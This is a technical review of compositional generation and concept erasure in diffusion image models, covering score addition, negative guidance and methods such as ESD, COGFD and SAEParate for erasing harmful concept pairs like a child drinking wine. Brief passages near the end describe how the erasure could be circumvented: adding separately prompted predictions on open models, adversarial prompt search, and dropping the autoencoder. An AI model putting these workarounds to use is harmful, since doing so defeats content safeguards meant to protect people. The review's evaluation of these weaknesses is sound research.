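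Noise also causes a problem when the formula is exactly right for finished pictures. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, explain it for the product of two distributions $q^1$ and $q^2$. The sampler needs the score of the product after noising, but the sum of the scores belongs to a different distribution, the product of the two noised distributions:

$$\int q^1(x_0)\,q^2(x_0)\,p(x_t\mid x_0)\,dx_0 \;\neq\; \int q^1(x_0)\,p(x_t\mid x_0)\,dx_0 \,\cdot \int q^2(x_0)\,p(x_t\mid x_0)\,dx_0$$

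Noising averages over all the clean images that could have led to $x_t$, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages.

*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the size of this error when the "images" are points in a plane and every distribution is a bell-shaped cloud. Suppose the cloud without a condition has variance 20 in both directions. The cloud for $a$ has variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the cloud for $b$ has variance 1 horizontally and 10 vertically. The correct combination has variance $1/(1/10 + 1/1 - 1/20) \approx 0.95$ in each direction, but a deterministic sampler that adds perfect scores produces a variance of $10 \times 1/20 = 0.5$. If the unconditional variance is 10 instead, both calculations give 1 and the error disappears, because each concept then changes the variance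 in only one direction.

To address this, Du and colleagues repeated the denoising update several times at each noise level before moving to the next, so that the samples could settle. The product of the noised distributions becomes the correct product as the noise goes to zero, so the intermediate stages don't need to match the ideal ones. They concluded that the sampler, not the model, caused the failed combinations.

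### Conditions for success

*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) defines a correct combination. The definition requires choosing, for each source distribution $p_i$, a function $\Pi_i$ that extracts the aspect to keep, such as the style of a set of oil paintings or the content of photographs of a particular dog. A distribution $\hat p$ is a projective composition if, for every $i$, samples from $\hat p$ and $p_i$ have the same distribution after $\Pi_i$ is applied. A projective composition of these two example sources can therefore produce oil paintings of the dog even if neither source contains one.

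The formula above can't meet this definition when no source contains the combination, because $p(x\mid a)\,p(x\mid b)/p(x)$ is zero wherever either conditional probability is zero. In the example with three classes, "blue" covers only circles and "triangle" covers only red shapes, so the product is zero for every image. Bradley and colleagues therefore allow a freely chosen background distribution $p_b$ in place of the unconditional one:

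$$\hat p(x) \propto p_b(x)\prod_i \frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)}$$

Ordinary denoising with the summed scores provably produces a correct combination if the scores are exact and the concepts meet a condition called Factorized Conditionals. This condition requires that the pixels can be divided into separate groups, one for each concept and one for the rest. Each concept changes only its own group and leaves all other pixels distributed as in the background, and the groups vary independently. Combining such concepts is like pasting objects into different parts of an empty scene.

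Bradley and colleagues tested this on rendered scenes in which each condition specified the location of one object. They tried to combine up to nine locations:

- With single-object training images and an empty scene as the background, the sum produced several objects correctly but got worse as the number rose. Shadows and overlaps violate the condition slightly.
- With the same single-object images but the unconditional distribution as the background, it failed and often produced no objects at all.
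- With training images of one to five objects, the unconditional background did work. The sum could produce more than five objects, although large numbers led to artefacts.

In cluttered scenes, the unconditional distribution looks roughly like a collection of independent objects, so it nearly meets the condition. Bradley and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the usual formula often works with text-to-image models, whose training pictures tend to contain many objects.

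Shape and colour don't occupy separate pixels. Suppose the background distribution is a red circle in a fixed place, and the two sources are a red triangle and a blue circle in the same place. A pixel inside the triangle but outside the circle would be red, because only the triangle differs from the background there. The sum would be a triangle with a blue middle and red corners.

The proof also covers concepts that separate after a rotation of the pixel space, and Bradley and colleagues think that style and content may separate in some space of more abstract features. For a general feature space, they prove that the formula still describes a correct combination, but they don't prove that denoising can reach it. In one test, yellow objects combined well with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with red, green, brown or grey ones. Yellow differed from the grey background only in the blue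 channel, and the colours that combined well with it had about the same blue value as the background. More elaborate samplers didn't fix the failed pairs.

In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, adding the predictions for "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" gave a sensible picture. Adding those for "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" didn't, because both prompts control the subject. By this reasoning, a child next to a glass of wine is easier to produce by addition than a child drinking from it, since drinking requires the hand, mouth and glass to fit together.

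### When the target lies outside the training data

The proofs assume exact scores, but a network only estimates them, and its estimates are best where it had training data. Soiffer and colleagues separated the approximation error in adding scores from the network's estimation error. They trained one small network on three clouds of points, a background and the clouds for $a$ and $b$ described above, and sampled the combination. They changed the variance of the background to place the target inside or outside the area that the training points covered.

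They also tried Feynman–Kac correction, which runs many copies of the sampling process side by side. At each step it weights each copy to compensate for the error in adding scores, then duplicates the copies with high weights and drops those with low ones.

The table shows the distance between the generated points and the correct ones, where 0 means a perfect match. The networks trained on 10,000 points, and each figure averages 30 runs. "Corrected" results use 256 copies. The standard deviations are calculated from the formula for the target.

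| Background variance | Concepts separate? | Target | Target's standard deviation | Learned scores | Learned, corrected | Exact scores | Exact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | inside | 1.00 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 20 | no | inside | 0.98 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| 1 | yes | outside | 3.16 | 0.395 | 2.821 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| 1.1 | no | outside | 2.29 | 0.852 | 2.832 | 0.638 | 0.082 |

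The correction works even outside the training data when the scores are exact, but with learned scores it makes the results there three to seven times worse. It selects between copies by comparing the scores, and outside the training data much of the difference between the scores comes from the network's mistakes.

The plain sum's error looks less severe relative to the width of the target. When the concepts were separate, the error was about 12% of the target's standard deviation outside the training data and 7% inside. It also fell from 0.97 to 0.39 as the training set grew from 100 to 10,000 points. When the concepts weren't separate, the error outside the training data was about 37% of the standard deviation. It would have been 28% even with exact scores, so most of it came from adding the scores.

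In a further test with several clusters of points, 16 copies reduced the error outside the training data from 3.96 to 2.17, but 256 copies reduced it only to 2.67. A moderate correction can therefore help even in this case.

Soiffer and colleagues then used pictures of rooms. In the harder setting, 95% of the background pictures were empty rooms, and only about 1.7% showed both a couch and a second object. Adding the predictions sometimes produced a couch and a painting together, but in the samples shown it never produced a couch and a coffee table, and many of those pictures were badly warped. A couch and a coffee table both take up floor space, while a painting hangs on the wall. The evidence is limited to sample pictures, with no accuracy figures, and the combination was rare in the data, not absent.

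Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in such settings no method applied only at generation time can efficiently produce the target. Their experiments make this plausible for ordinary models, but tested only one kind of correction. Still, the results limit Du and colleagues' conclusion that the sampler is to blame, because a better sampler helps where the network's scores are good but can make the output worse where they are not.

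The cube model's success is consistent with this, because that model didn't need to add separate predictions. Soiffer and colleagues also found that combining worked worse when each source had its own network than when all sources shared one, so learning the concepts together seems to help.

### One request or several

Two studies with handwritten digits reached opposite results on whether adding predictions has any advantage when a model accepts both concepts in one request.

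Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, trained models on coloured digits and measured how often both the digit and the colour were right:

| Combinations in the training data | One request | Added predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All, unevenly common | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Only some | 33.14% | 7.40% |

Adding predictions was worse in every case, and by far the worst when some combinations were missing. Gaudi and colleagues also calculated the probabilities implied by the models' predictions and found that digit and colour were not independent given the image. This dependence grew as the training data became less even. To reduce it, they add a term to the training loss that penalises the dependence, which changes the model before its predictions are added.

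Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, trained models on pictures of two digits side by side and tested them on eight pairs missing from the training data, generating 300 images of each pair. When the diffusion model received both digits in one request, it made 323 errors in 2,400 images. Adding together separate predictions for the left and right digits reduced this to 171. With flow matching, a related method in which the network predicts a direction from noise to image, the same change reduced errors from 158 to 99.

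The layout of the pictures probably explains the disagreement. Two digits side by side occupy separate pixels, which is close to the condition Bradley and colleagues describe, while a digit and its colour share pixels.

Doan and colleagues also tested when in the denoising process addition matters. They added predictions only during a short window and used the single request for all other steps. For the diffusion model, adding predictions during the first 15% of the process worked best, raising accuracy from 87.2% to 92.5%. This fits the evidence that diffusion models settle the layout early. For flow matching, the best window ran from 10% to 25% of the process, but the gain was only 1.1 percentage points.

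Doan and colleagues call this window the "semantic bifurcation window" and describe it as an intermediate phase in which the two kinds of prediction diverge, while at the start and end they nearly agree. This description is hard to reconcile with a best window that begins at the first step. Perhaps small early differences matter because all later steps build on them. The reported gains may also be slightly too high, because Doan and colleagues tried many windows and reported the best one.

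*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* avoids adding the network's conditional scores. It starts from one example picture of the missing combination:

1. Add noise to the picture at several noise levels, and follow the model's unconditional score uphill from each noisy version to a nearby peak in probability.
2. Describe each peak as a bell-shaped distribution around a clean image.
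3. Select the peaks that together best match the example, and multiply them. Each peak gets more weight in the pixels that it matches well.
4. Use the score of this product in place of the conditional prediction during guided sampling.

The product of bell-shaped distributions is also bell-shaped, so the method can calculate the product's score exactly at every noise level. This removes the mismatch between adding noise to the product and multiplying the noised distributions.

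The method only partly answers Soiffer and colleagues. Sampling still uses the network's unconditional predictions, and the method needs an example picture of the target, which supplies some of the missing information. On coloured digits and faces, it outperformed sampling based on either the example alone or the nearest trained class, but neither is a very demanding comparison.

### Subtracting a concept

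Text encoders handle words such as "without" poorly. In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) say that Stable Diffusion will almost certainly draw a moustache when prompted for a gentleman without one. Users therefore put "moustache" in a separate negative prompt, and the sampler subtracts that prompt's direction from the prediction.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trained this subtraction into the model itself. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), is old by the standards of the field, but researchers still use it for comparison, as in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). Its objective divides the original distribution by a power of the probability that an image shows the unwanted concept $c$:

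$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

$$s_{\text{new}}(x) = s(x) - \eta\,\big(s(x\mid c) - s(x)\big)$$

This is guidance with the sign reversed. To train it into the model, Gandikota and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Generate a partly denoised image $x_t$ with the prompt $c$, using the model they are changing.
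2. Run a frozen copy of the original model on $x_t$, with and without the prompt.
3. Combine the two predictions into the target $\epsilon(x_t,t) - \eta\,[\epsilon(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon(x_t,t)]$.
4. Adjust the model so that its own prediction for the prompt $c$ moves closer to this target.

They used 1,000 such updates on Stable Diffusion v1.4, usually with $\eta = 1$. Training needs only a short description of the concept and no pictures from outside the model.

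Dividing by a concept's probability favours images that are as unlike the concept as possible, instead of treating all images without it equally. With $\eta = 1$, an image with a 0.1% chance of showing the concept gets ten times the boost of an image with a 1% chance, although almost certainly neither shows it. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* also warns that a negation can be ill-defined, since "not dark" could mean bright or random noise.

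Koulischer and colleagues derived the exact target for "not $c$" by multiplying by $1-P(c\mid x)$ instead. With $p = P(c\mid x)$, the score becomes

$$s(x\mid \text{not } c) = s(x) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(s(x\mid c)-s(x)\big)$$

The push is now strong when the concept is probably present and almost zero when it is probably absent. In a one-dimensional example where $p$ could be calculated exactly, varying the strength this way reproduced the correct distribution, while a fixed strength failed completely.

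### Subtracting a combination

The following derivation is original and doesn't come from these papers. It applies both formulas to $c$ = "$a$ and $b$", with $a$ for "child" and $b$ for "wine", and assumes again that the two are independent given the noisy image. The probability of the combination is then

$$q = P(a\mid x)\,P(b\mid x)$$

A logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the ESD score is

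$$s_{\text{ESD}}(x) = s(x) - \eta\,\nabla\log P(a\mid x) - \eta\,\nabla\log P(b\mid x)$$

One term pushes away from children and the other pushes away from wine. The push away from children doesn't depend on wine, so it applies equally to a child with a glass of juice.

The exact target, "not both", multiplies $P(x)$ by $1-q$. Its score is

$$s_{\text{exact}}(x) = s(x) - \frac{q}{1-q}\,\big(\nabla\log P(a\mid x) + \nabla\log P(b\mid x)\big)$$

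The directions are the same, but the weight now depends on whether both concepts are present:

| P(child) | P(wine) | $q$ | Exact weight | ESD weight with $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The exact weight is about 43 times larger when the picture probably shows a child and wine than when it probably shows a child without wine, so no fixed $\eta$ can fit both cases. A value of 4.3 would fit the forbidden picture but push far too hard against harmless pictures of children, while 0.1 would avoid that problem but hardly affect the forbidden picture.

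The independence assumption is doubtful for the reasons given earlier, especially at intermediate noise levels. It matters less for the push away from children, because $P(a,b\mid x) = P(a\mid x)\,P(b\mid a,x)$ always holds, so the gradient includes $\nabla\log P(a\mid x)$ even without independence. The other term then becomes $\nabla\log P(b\mid a,x)$, which could strengthen the push or partly cancel it.

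The derivation also assumes that the network's prediction for the prompt "a child drinking wine" matches these probabilities. In practice, ESD uses the network's prediction for the whole phrase, which may include something specific to the combination. ESD also trains the network to change its response to that phrase only, using images generated from it. The network's response to "a child" gets worse only if the change spreads through the shared weights, and how far it spreads has to be measured.

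The exact target looks different when a user asks only for a child. Given that the picture shows a child, "not both" simply means "no wine", so under the same assumptions the score is

$$s(x\mid a, \text{not both}) = s(x\mid a) - \frac{P(b\mid x)}{1-P(b\mid x)}\,\nabla\log P(b\mid x)$$

This formula does not push the image away from children. Swapping the two concepts gives the formula for a request for wine. A developer who controls generation could therefore subtract wine from requests for children and children from requests for wine, instead of subtracting the combination from every request.

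Any such weight requires an estimate of how likely the concept is in a half-finished picture. Koulischer and colleagues estimate this by comparing, at each step, how well the predictions with and without the concept account for the path the image has taken. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) object that the weight is extremely sensitive when the estimate is close to 1. The weight is 49 at a probability of 0.98 and 99 at 0.99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles it, and practical versions limit the estimate. They also point out that the absence of a concept described in free text isn't one coherent class of images. For example, "not both" covers children with juice, adults with wine, and every landscape.

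Choi and colleagues instead use the network's own predictions to estimate how strongly the unwanted concept is present. They subtract only when the estimate exceeds a threshold, and in proportion to the excess. This could in principle leave images of a child with juice unchanged, but only if the estimate responds to the combination and not to the child alone. Their tests cover nudity, violence and artistic style, so they don't show whether the estimate would do this.

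## Erasing a combination while keeping its parts

According to the formulas, training a model with ESD to avoid "a child drinking wine" should also push it away from children and from wine. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of damage for style-subject pairs. After ESD erased a pair such as dogs in Van Gogh style, the model could hardly draw any other subject in that style.

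### The UnlearnCanvas benchmark

Zhang and colleagues started with 20 photographs of each of 20 subjects, such as dogs, towers and the sea, and used an online service to redraw each photograph in 60 styles. This gave them 24,000 images, each with a known subject and style. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on these images and trained a classifier to recognize the subject and style of a generated picture.

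Artistic style is normally hard to score. On WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, a classifier recognized the intended style in only 57% of the pictures from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.0. The styles in UnlearnCanvas are uniform enough to raise that figure to 98%.

Zhang and colleagues then used nine erasure methods to remove single pairs. The table shows four of the methods, and its last three columns give the classifier's accuracy on prompts the model should still handle.

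| Method | Pair removed | Other subjects, same style | Same subject, other styles | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4% | 4.9% | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| UCE | 76.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 35.4% |
| FMN | 45.4% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 83.3% |
| SalUn | 42.2% | 62.5% | 70.9% | 87.3% |

UCE rewrites the cross-attention weights so that the model generates something else when given the unwanted phrase. FMN lowers the attention values for the phrase. SalUn retrains only the weights that matter most for the target and replaces the target with another concept chosen at random.

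ESD damaged prompts that share a part with the erased pair much more than unrelated ones, as the derivation predicts. Zhang and colleagues think this is because ESD trains on a single prompt, which doesn't specify where the erased area should end. FMN and SalUn kept far more of the parts, but the pair survived in more than half of the images. Four of the nine methods removed the pair more than half the time, and all four scored below 36% on prompts that shared its style or subject.

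The "removed" column can overstate success, because it counts any image in which the classifier doesn't recognize the target, including ruined images.

### Concept combination erasing

In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) defined removing a combination as a separate problem, and their main example was children drinking wine. They write a combination as $m = c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_k$, where each $c_i$ is a concept and $\wedge$ means "and". A theme $d$ is a label for what a picture shows, such as "underage drinking". The goal is to change the model's weights so that it is much less likely to draw images of theme $d$, while its ability to draw other themes stays nearly the same.

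The definition refers to themes because many combinations express the same theme. A developer who erases "kids drink wine" will also want to stop "boys drink beer", and there is no standard list of such phrases. Similarly, after a developer erases the name "Superman", a model may still draw him when asked for a man in blue tights and a red cape.

The parts also have to survive, whereas with a single concept such as nudity, a developer can accept losing everything connected with it.

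### A graph of related phrases

Nie and colleagues call their method COGFD. It first builds a list of phrases for the theme, using two copies of the language model GPT-4 with different instructions:

1. The developer supplies one combination, such as "kids drink wine".
2. The first copy, the Generator, splits it into its parts (kid, drink, wine). It also lists equivalent combinations ("children consume wine") and ones that the original includes ("minor imbibes wine"). It does the same for each part, so "kid" leads to "toddler" and "wine" to "red wine".
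3. The second copy, the Reviewer, looks for mistakes and sends the list back until it finds no more.
4. The program picks one of the new combinations, repeats the process and merges the results into one graph.

Nie and colleagues used two rounds for harmful themes and one for UnlearnCanvas pairs.

In the published example, the Generator proposed "youth drinks beverage" as a case of kids drinking wine, and the Reviewer changed it to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". Without this correction, fine-tuning would have targeted children drinking juice. The final graph still contains other mistakes, such as listing "alcoholic beverage" as a kind of wine, when wine is a kind of alcoholic beverage. This one is harmless here, since a developer who objects to children drinking wine will object to other alcohol too.

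### Changing the combination and holding the parts fixed

The second stage fine-tunes the model's cross-attention layers. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original by measuring how far their noise predictions differ for a prompt $p$:

$$D(p) = \sum_{t=T-\tau}^{T} \big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,p) - \epsilon_{\tilde\theta}(x_t,t,p)\big\rVert$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights being trained, $\tilde\theta$ the frozen ones, and the double bars the size of the difference. The sum covers only the noisiest levels, from $T-\tau$ to $T$, where the model determines the large-scale features.

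The loss for a combination $m$ with parts $c_1, \ldots, c_k$ is

$$L = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{D(c_1)+\dots+D(c_k)}$$

The first term shrinks as the prediction for the combination moves away from the original prediction, and the second grows as the predictions for the parts move away from theirs. In each training round, the program draws several combinations from the graph, looks up their parts, adds up the losses and adjusts the weights.

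Nie and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which strongly favours keeping the parts. Before training, every $D$ is 0 and the loss is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Changing the combination completely can lower the loss by at most 0.1. Changes to the parts cancel that reduction once the parts' distances add up to about 0.105, because $0.9 \times e^{0.105} \approx 1$.

The exponential also limits how hard the loss pushes against the combination. At $D(m) = 3$, the model has already achieved 95% of the possible reduction in loss, so increasing $D(m)$ further makes little difference. A loss that simply rewarded distance would keep pushing forever and would probably ruin much more of the model.

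The loss doesn't say what the model should draw in place of the combination, only that its prediction should differ from the old one.

### Which denoising steps matter

Nie and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with pairs from UnlearnCanvas. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 33.1 to 22.4 for the erased combinations, but only from 31.4 to 29.8 for their parts. They then repeated the training on other ranges of noise levels, where 1000 is almost pure noise:

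| Noise levels used in training | Combinations | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| 0–250 | 31.0 | 30.2 |
| 250–500 | 31.1 | 30.1 |
| 500–750 | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| 750–1000 | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| 900–1000 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| 990–1000 | 23.1 | 30.1 |

Training on the less noisy levels weakened the parts about as much but barely affected the combinations. Training on only the noisiest 1% of levels worked nearly as well as training on the noisiest quarter. The paper ranks the ranges by how much the combinations lost relative to the parts. The noisiest quarter scored 8.2 and the noisiest 1% scored 6.9, but the first score has a standard deviation of 3.4, so the difference means little.

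Nie and colleagues conclude that the method separates the large-scale features of the two concepts, but the result also fits a simpler explanation. Later denoising steps build on the first ones, so sending the picture in another direction at the very start is enough to prevent the combination, whether or not the method separates anything inside the network.

The graph also contributes to the results. When Nie and colleagues left out the links between combinations and their parts, the score for the parts dropped to 25.0, because the loss no longer held anything fixed. When they left out the equivalent phrases, the score for combinations only fell to 27.7.

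It is hard to say how close 22.4 is to complete removal, because the paper gives no score for pictures that show neither part.

Erasing "child and flowers" with COGFD did little damage to unrelated images. Nie and colleagues used the edited model to generate images for captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The average CLIP score was 30.7, compared with 30.9 for the original model and about 30.1 for models edited with ESD or UCE.

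### Ten themes and 99 other phrases

To test whether erasing one phrase removes a whole theme, Nie and colleagues used ChatGPT to help write 100 prompts for each of ten themes. They gave each erasure method one prompt per theme, such as "child drinking wine", and tested the model on the other 99, including "underage teen with a cocktail". They generated five images per prompt, or 495 per theme, and people judged whether each image showed the theme.

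COGFD left the fewest unwanted images in all ten themes. The paper shows these results only as bars and doesn't report how many people judged the images, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which method had produced each picture. These details matter because a viewer has to guess both how old someone is and what is in the glass.

COGFD also had an advantage in the comparison that has little to do with its loss, because it could train on a whole graph of related phrases while the other methods had a single phrase. A fairer test would give every method the same phrases. OpenAI's language models also generated both the graph and the test prompts, so the graph may cover the test prompts better than it would cover what real users write.

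COGFD deliberately keeps the predictions for "a child" and "a glass of wine" almost unchanged, so users of an open model could also get around it by running the two prompts separately and adding the predictions, without using an erased phrase. Nie and colleagues didn't test this workaround, and it may be a problem for every method that keeps both parts intact.

### When to stop erasing

The clearest evidence that the model keeps the parts comes from 100 UnlearnCanvas pairs, made from ten subjects and ten styles. Nie and colleagues erased each pair and tested the model on the others. The table shows accuracy on prompts that share the erased pair's subject or style.

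| Method | Subject correct, shared subject | Style correct, shared style |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| COGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| CA | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

CA trains the model to treat the target like a chosen substitute concept. ESD is the weakest method here, so the contrast with it looks especially large. SalUn comes close to COGFD on subjects, and FMN comes close on styles, with both differences within the reported variation. Only COGFD did well on both. SalUn and FMN seem to remove a pair mostly by damaging one of its two concepts.

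These figures depend on when the fine-tuning stops. Nie and colleagues trained each model until the classifier recognized neither the subject nor the style in images for the erased prompt. This is much stricter than removing the combination, since a watercolour of a cat would be enough to remove "cat in sketch style". Even if a model quickly learned to draw that watercolour, its training would have to continue until the cat was gone too, and it could lose the ability to draw cats in general.

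The rule may explain why the same methods scored differently in the two tests, even though Nie and colleagues used the code from UnlearnCanvas. SalUn kept 62.5% of the images with a shared style in UnlearnCanvas and 42.8% in Nie and colleagues' test. It had removed only 42% of its targets in UnlearnCanvas, so the stricter rule probably required more erasure. ESD's figure rose from 4.9% to 41.1%, perhaps because the rule allowed erasure to stop sooner. The tests also use different pairs, so comparing percentages across papers is risky.

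### What the model should draw instead

A model that must avoid showing a child drinking wine has to answer a request for that scene with a different picture. It could replace the wine with juice, replace the child with an adult, or draw something unrelated. Someone illustrating a family dinner would probably prefer the juice, while a wine merchant would prefer the adult. The definition of concept combination erasing doesn't specify which of these two is right, and neither satisfies the stopping rule, because each keeps a recognizable part of the combination.

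Zhang and colleagues examined the images models generate after a method erases a subject. With ESD, the images had no clear subject, only shapes like waves or trees, and the classifier mostly labelled them "sea" or "trees". SalUn replaced the erased subjects with 11 different ones, and its images kept more of their style.

The choice of replacement also affects how well the model keeps its other concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes concepts as a graph in which each link shows how strongly erasing one concept affects another. Erasing a concept mostly affected those near it in the graph, and choosing the replacement with this in mind preserved harmless concepts almost perfectly.

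In *CoreUnlearn*, Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) try to change as little as possible. They split the effect of a concept's name on the noise prediction into four components and alter mainly the one that changes with the wording but not with the starting noise. After they erased single objects from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a classifier still recognized the erased object in 9.4% of images. It recognized other objects in 87.8% of images, down from 90.5% before the erasure. For the other methods they compared, that figure was at most 84.5%.

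CoreUnlearn removes single concepts, so it doesn't show how to handle a pair of them. But if smaller changes damage a model less, replacing only the drink should be safer than removing the child, the drink and the scene around them.

### Who chooses the themes

Nie and colleagues chose the ten themes themselves. Five are about minors: drinking, smoking, driving, using weapons and working. The others are drunk driving, weapons in schools, pregnant women smoking, Muslims with pork, and Muslims drinking alcohol. (The paper's section on limitations says that the set covers only minors, which doesn't match this list.)

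Some of these pictures have legitimate uses. A history book may need an image of children working in a factory, and a health campaign may need one of a pregnant woman with a cigarette. Erasing the two themes about Muslims is harder to defend. One test prompt describes a woman in a hijab sipping a cocktail, and drinking alcohol is legal in many countries. A model that fails to draw her but draws other women with cocktails treats people differently because of their religion.

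GPT-4 makes further choices when it expands the theme. The published graph treats "youth" as equivalent to "child" and includes adolescents, but "youth" can also describe someone of 20, who can legally drink in most countries. A developer who types in one phrase might never notice that the erasure also covers young adults. The graph is at least an ordinary list that people can read and correct before fine-tuning starts. With ESD, they can find out what else was erased only by testing the finished model.

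### Switching off sparse features

COGFD changes the model's weights, whereas SAEParate leaves them unchanged and edits the network's internal values during generation. Kim, Jung and colleagues introduced SAEParate in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (May 2026) and used it to remove pairs drawn from UnlearnCanvas. It extends SAeUron, which Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja introduced in 2025.

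Both methods rely on a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the internal values in a form that is easier to take apart:

1. While Stable Diffusion draws known subjects and styles, record the values at one layer. Each position in the image has a vector of 1,280 numbers.
2. Train the autoencoder to turn each vector into 20,480 features, set nearly all of them to zero, and rebuild the original vector from the rest. In SAEParate, about 64 features per position stay active when the targets are pairs.
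3. Find the features that respond to the target, such as dogs in cartoon style, much more than to other images.
4. During generation, multiply those features by a negative number whenever they are unusually active, then turn the features back into a vector and let the model continue.

For the third step, both methods give feature $i$ a score at each denoising step $t$. With $\mu_i$ for its average activity on images of the target and $\nu_i$ for its average on other images, the score is

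$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\sum_j \mu_j} - \frac{\nu_i}{\sum_j \nu_j}$$

Dividing by the total activity prevents features that respond to almost everything from ranking high.

SAeUron trains its autoencoder only to rebuild the vectors, so one feature can serve several concepts. If cartoon dogs and cartoon flowers share a feature, suppressing it for the dogs also damages the flowers. SAEParate therefore adds a second loss that separates the pairs. For two images $i$ and $j$ of the same pair, it is

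$$\ell_{ij} = -\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/0.07)}{\sum_{k\neq i} w_{ik}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/0.07)}$$

The vector $u_i$ summarizes the features of image $i$, with most weight on the areas that cross-attention connects to the words for the subject and style. The loss is low when images with the same subject and style have similar features and all other images have different ones. The weight $w_{ik}$ is 4 if images $i$ and $k$ share only the subject or only the style, and 1 otherwise, so the loss puts the most weight on separating the cases that erasure tends to damage. Kim and colleagues also add a layer to the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, because a single layer couldn't separate the concepts well enough.

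| Method | Pair removed | Other subjects, same style | Same subject, other styles | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEParate, tuned for each pair | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| SAEParate, one setting for all pairs | 94.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% | not reported |

SAEParate did far better than SAeUron and all nine methods in the original benchmark. Part of its lead comes from tuning, because Kim and colleagues used a set of validation prompts to choose the number of features and the multiplier separately for each of the 50 pairs. For example, they used 2 features and a multiplier of −3 for dogs in cartoon style, and 13 features and a multiplier of −11 for frogs in crayon style. The last row shows one of the best fixed settings, which kept about 7 to 9 percentage points less of the related images but still did much better than SAeUron.

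SAEParate succeeds by training its autoencoder to give each pair its own features. A network that combines concepts freely would instead represent a cartoon dog using one set of features for "dog" and another for "cartoon". Separate features make the pair easy to switch off, but the method requires labelled examples, and the developer has to name the target pairs before training the autoencoder, which took about 69 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Combining 20 subjects with 50 styles gives 1,000 pairs, but there is no such limit on the things people might put next to a child in an image.

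Kim and colleagues didn't test pairs left out of the target list. In a related test with single styles, the method removed 97.0% of the styles the autoencoder was trained on and 72.6% of those it wasn't.

### Where sparse features still fail

In a version that Kim and colleagues trained on an eighth of the data, rewording the prompts reduced the removal of pairs from 86.2% to 81.3% and did not affect the related images. Most other tests used single concepts. When an attack searched for a prompt to bring back an erased subject, removal dropped from 94.9% to 49.7%. SAeUron's removal rate was lower, at 34.2%.

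Removing several subjects in turn also made the method less effective. After five subjects, its removal rate ranged from 67% to 98% depending on the target, and its accuracy on everything else had fallen from 97% to 88%. SAeUron removed the targets almost completely in this test, but its accuracy on everything else fell to 5%.

The most realistic test, the one closest to what a company would want to prevent, used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and treated "naked woman" and "naked man" as separate targets that share a concept. With "naked woman" switched off, a nudity detector found 89 exposed female body parts in images for sexual prompts, about a quarter of the 340 it found with the original model. The number of exposed male body parts didn't change, but there were only 14 to begin with.

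The autoencoder takes up only 200 megabytes and slows generation by about 2%, but the model itself can still produce everything without it. Kim and colleagues present the option of removing the autoencoder as an advantage, and it is one for a company that runs the model on its own servers. But anyone who downloads an open model can leave the autoencoder out, so the method offers no protection for open models. COGFD at least changes the weights that people download.

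### Newer models

All the results on concept pairs so far come from Stable Diffusion v1.5, a 2022 model. COGFD fine-tunes its cross-attention layers, and SAEParate uses them to find the relevant parts of an image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has no separate cross-attention layers and processes image and text together in every block, so information about an erased concept can remain in the text representations and return to the image after an intervention.

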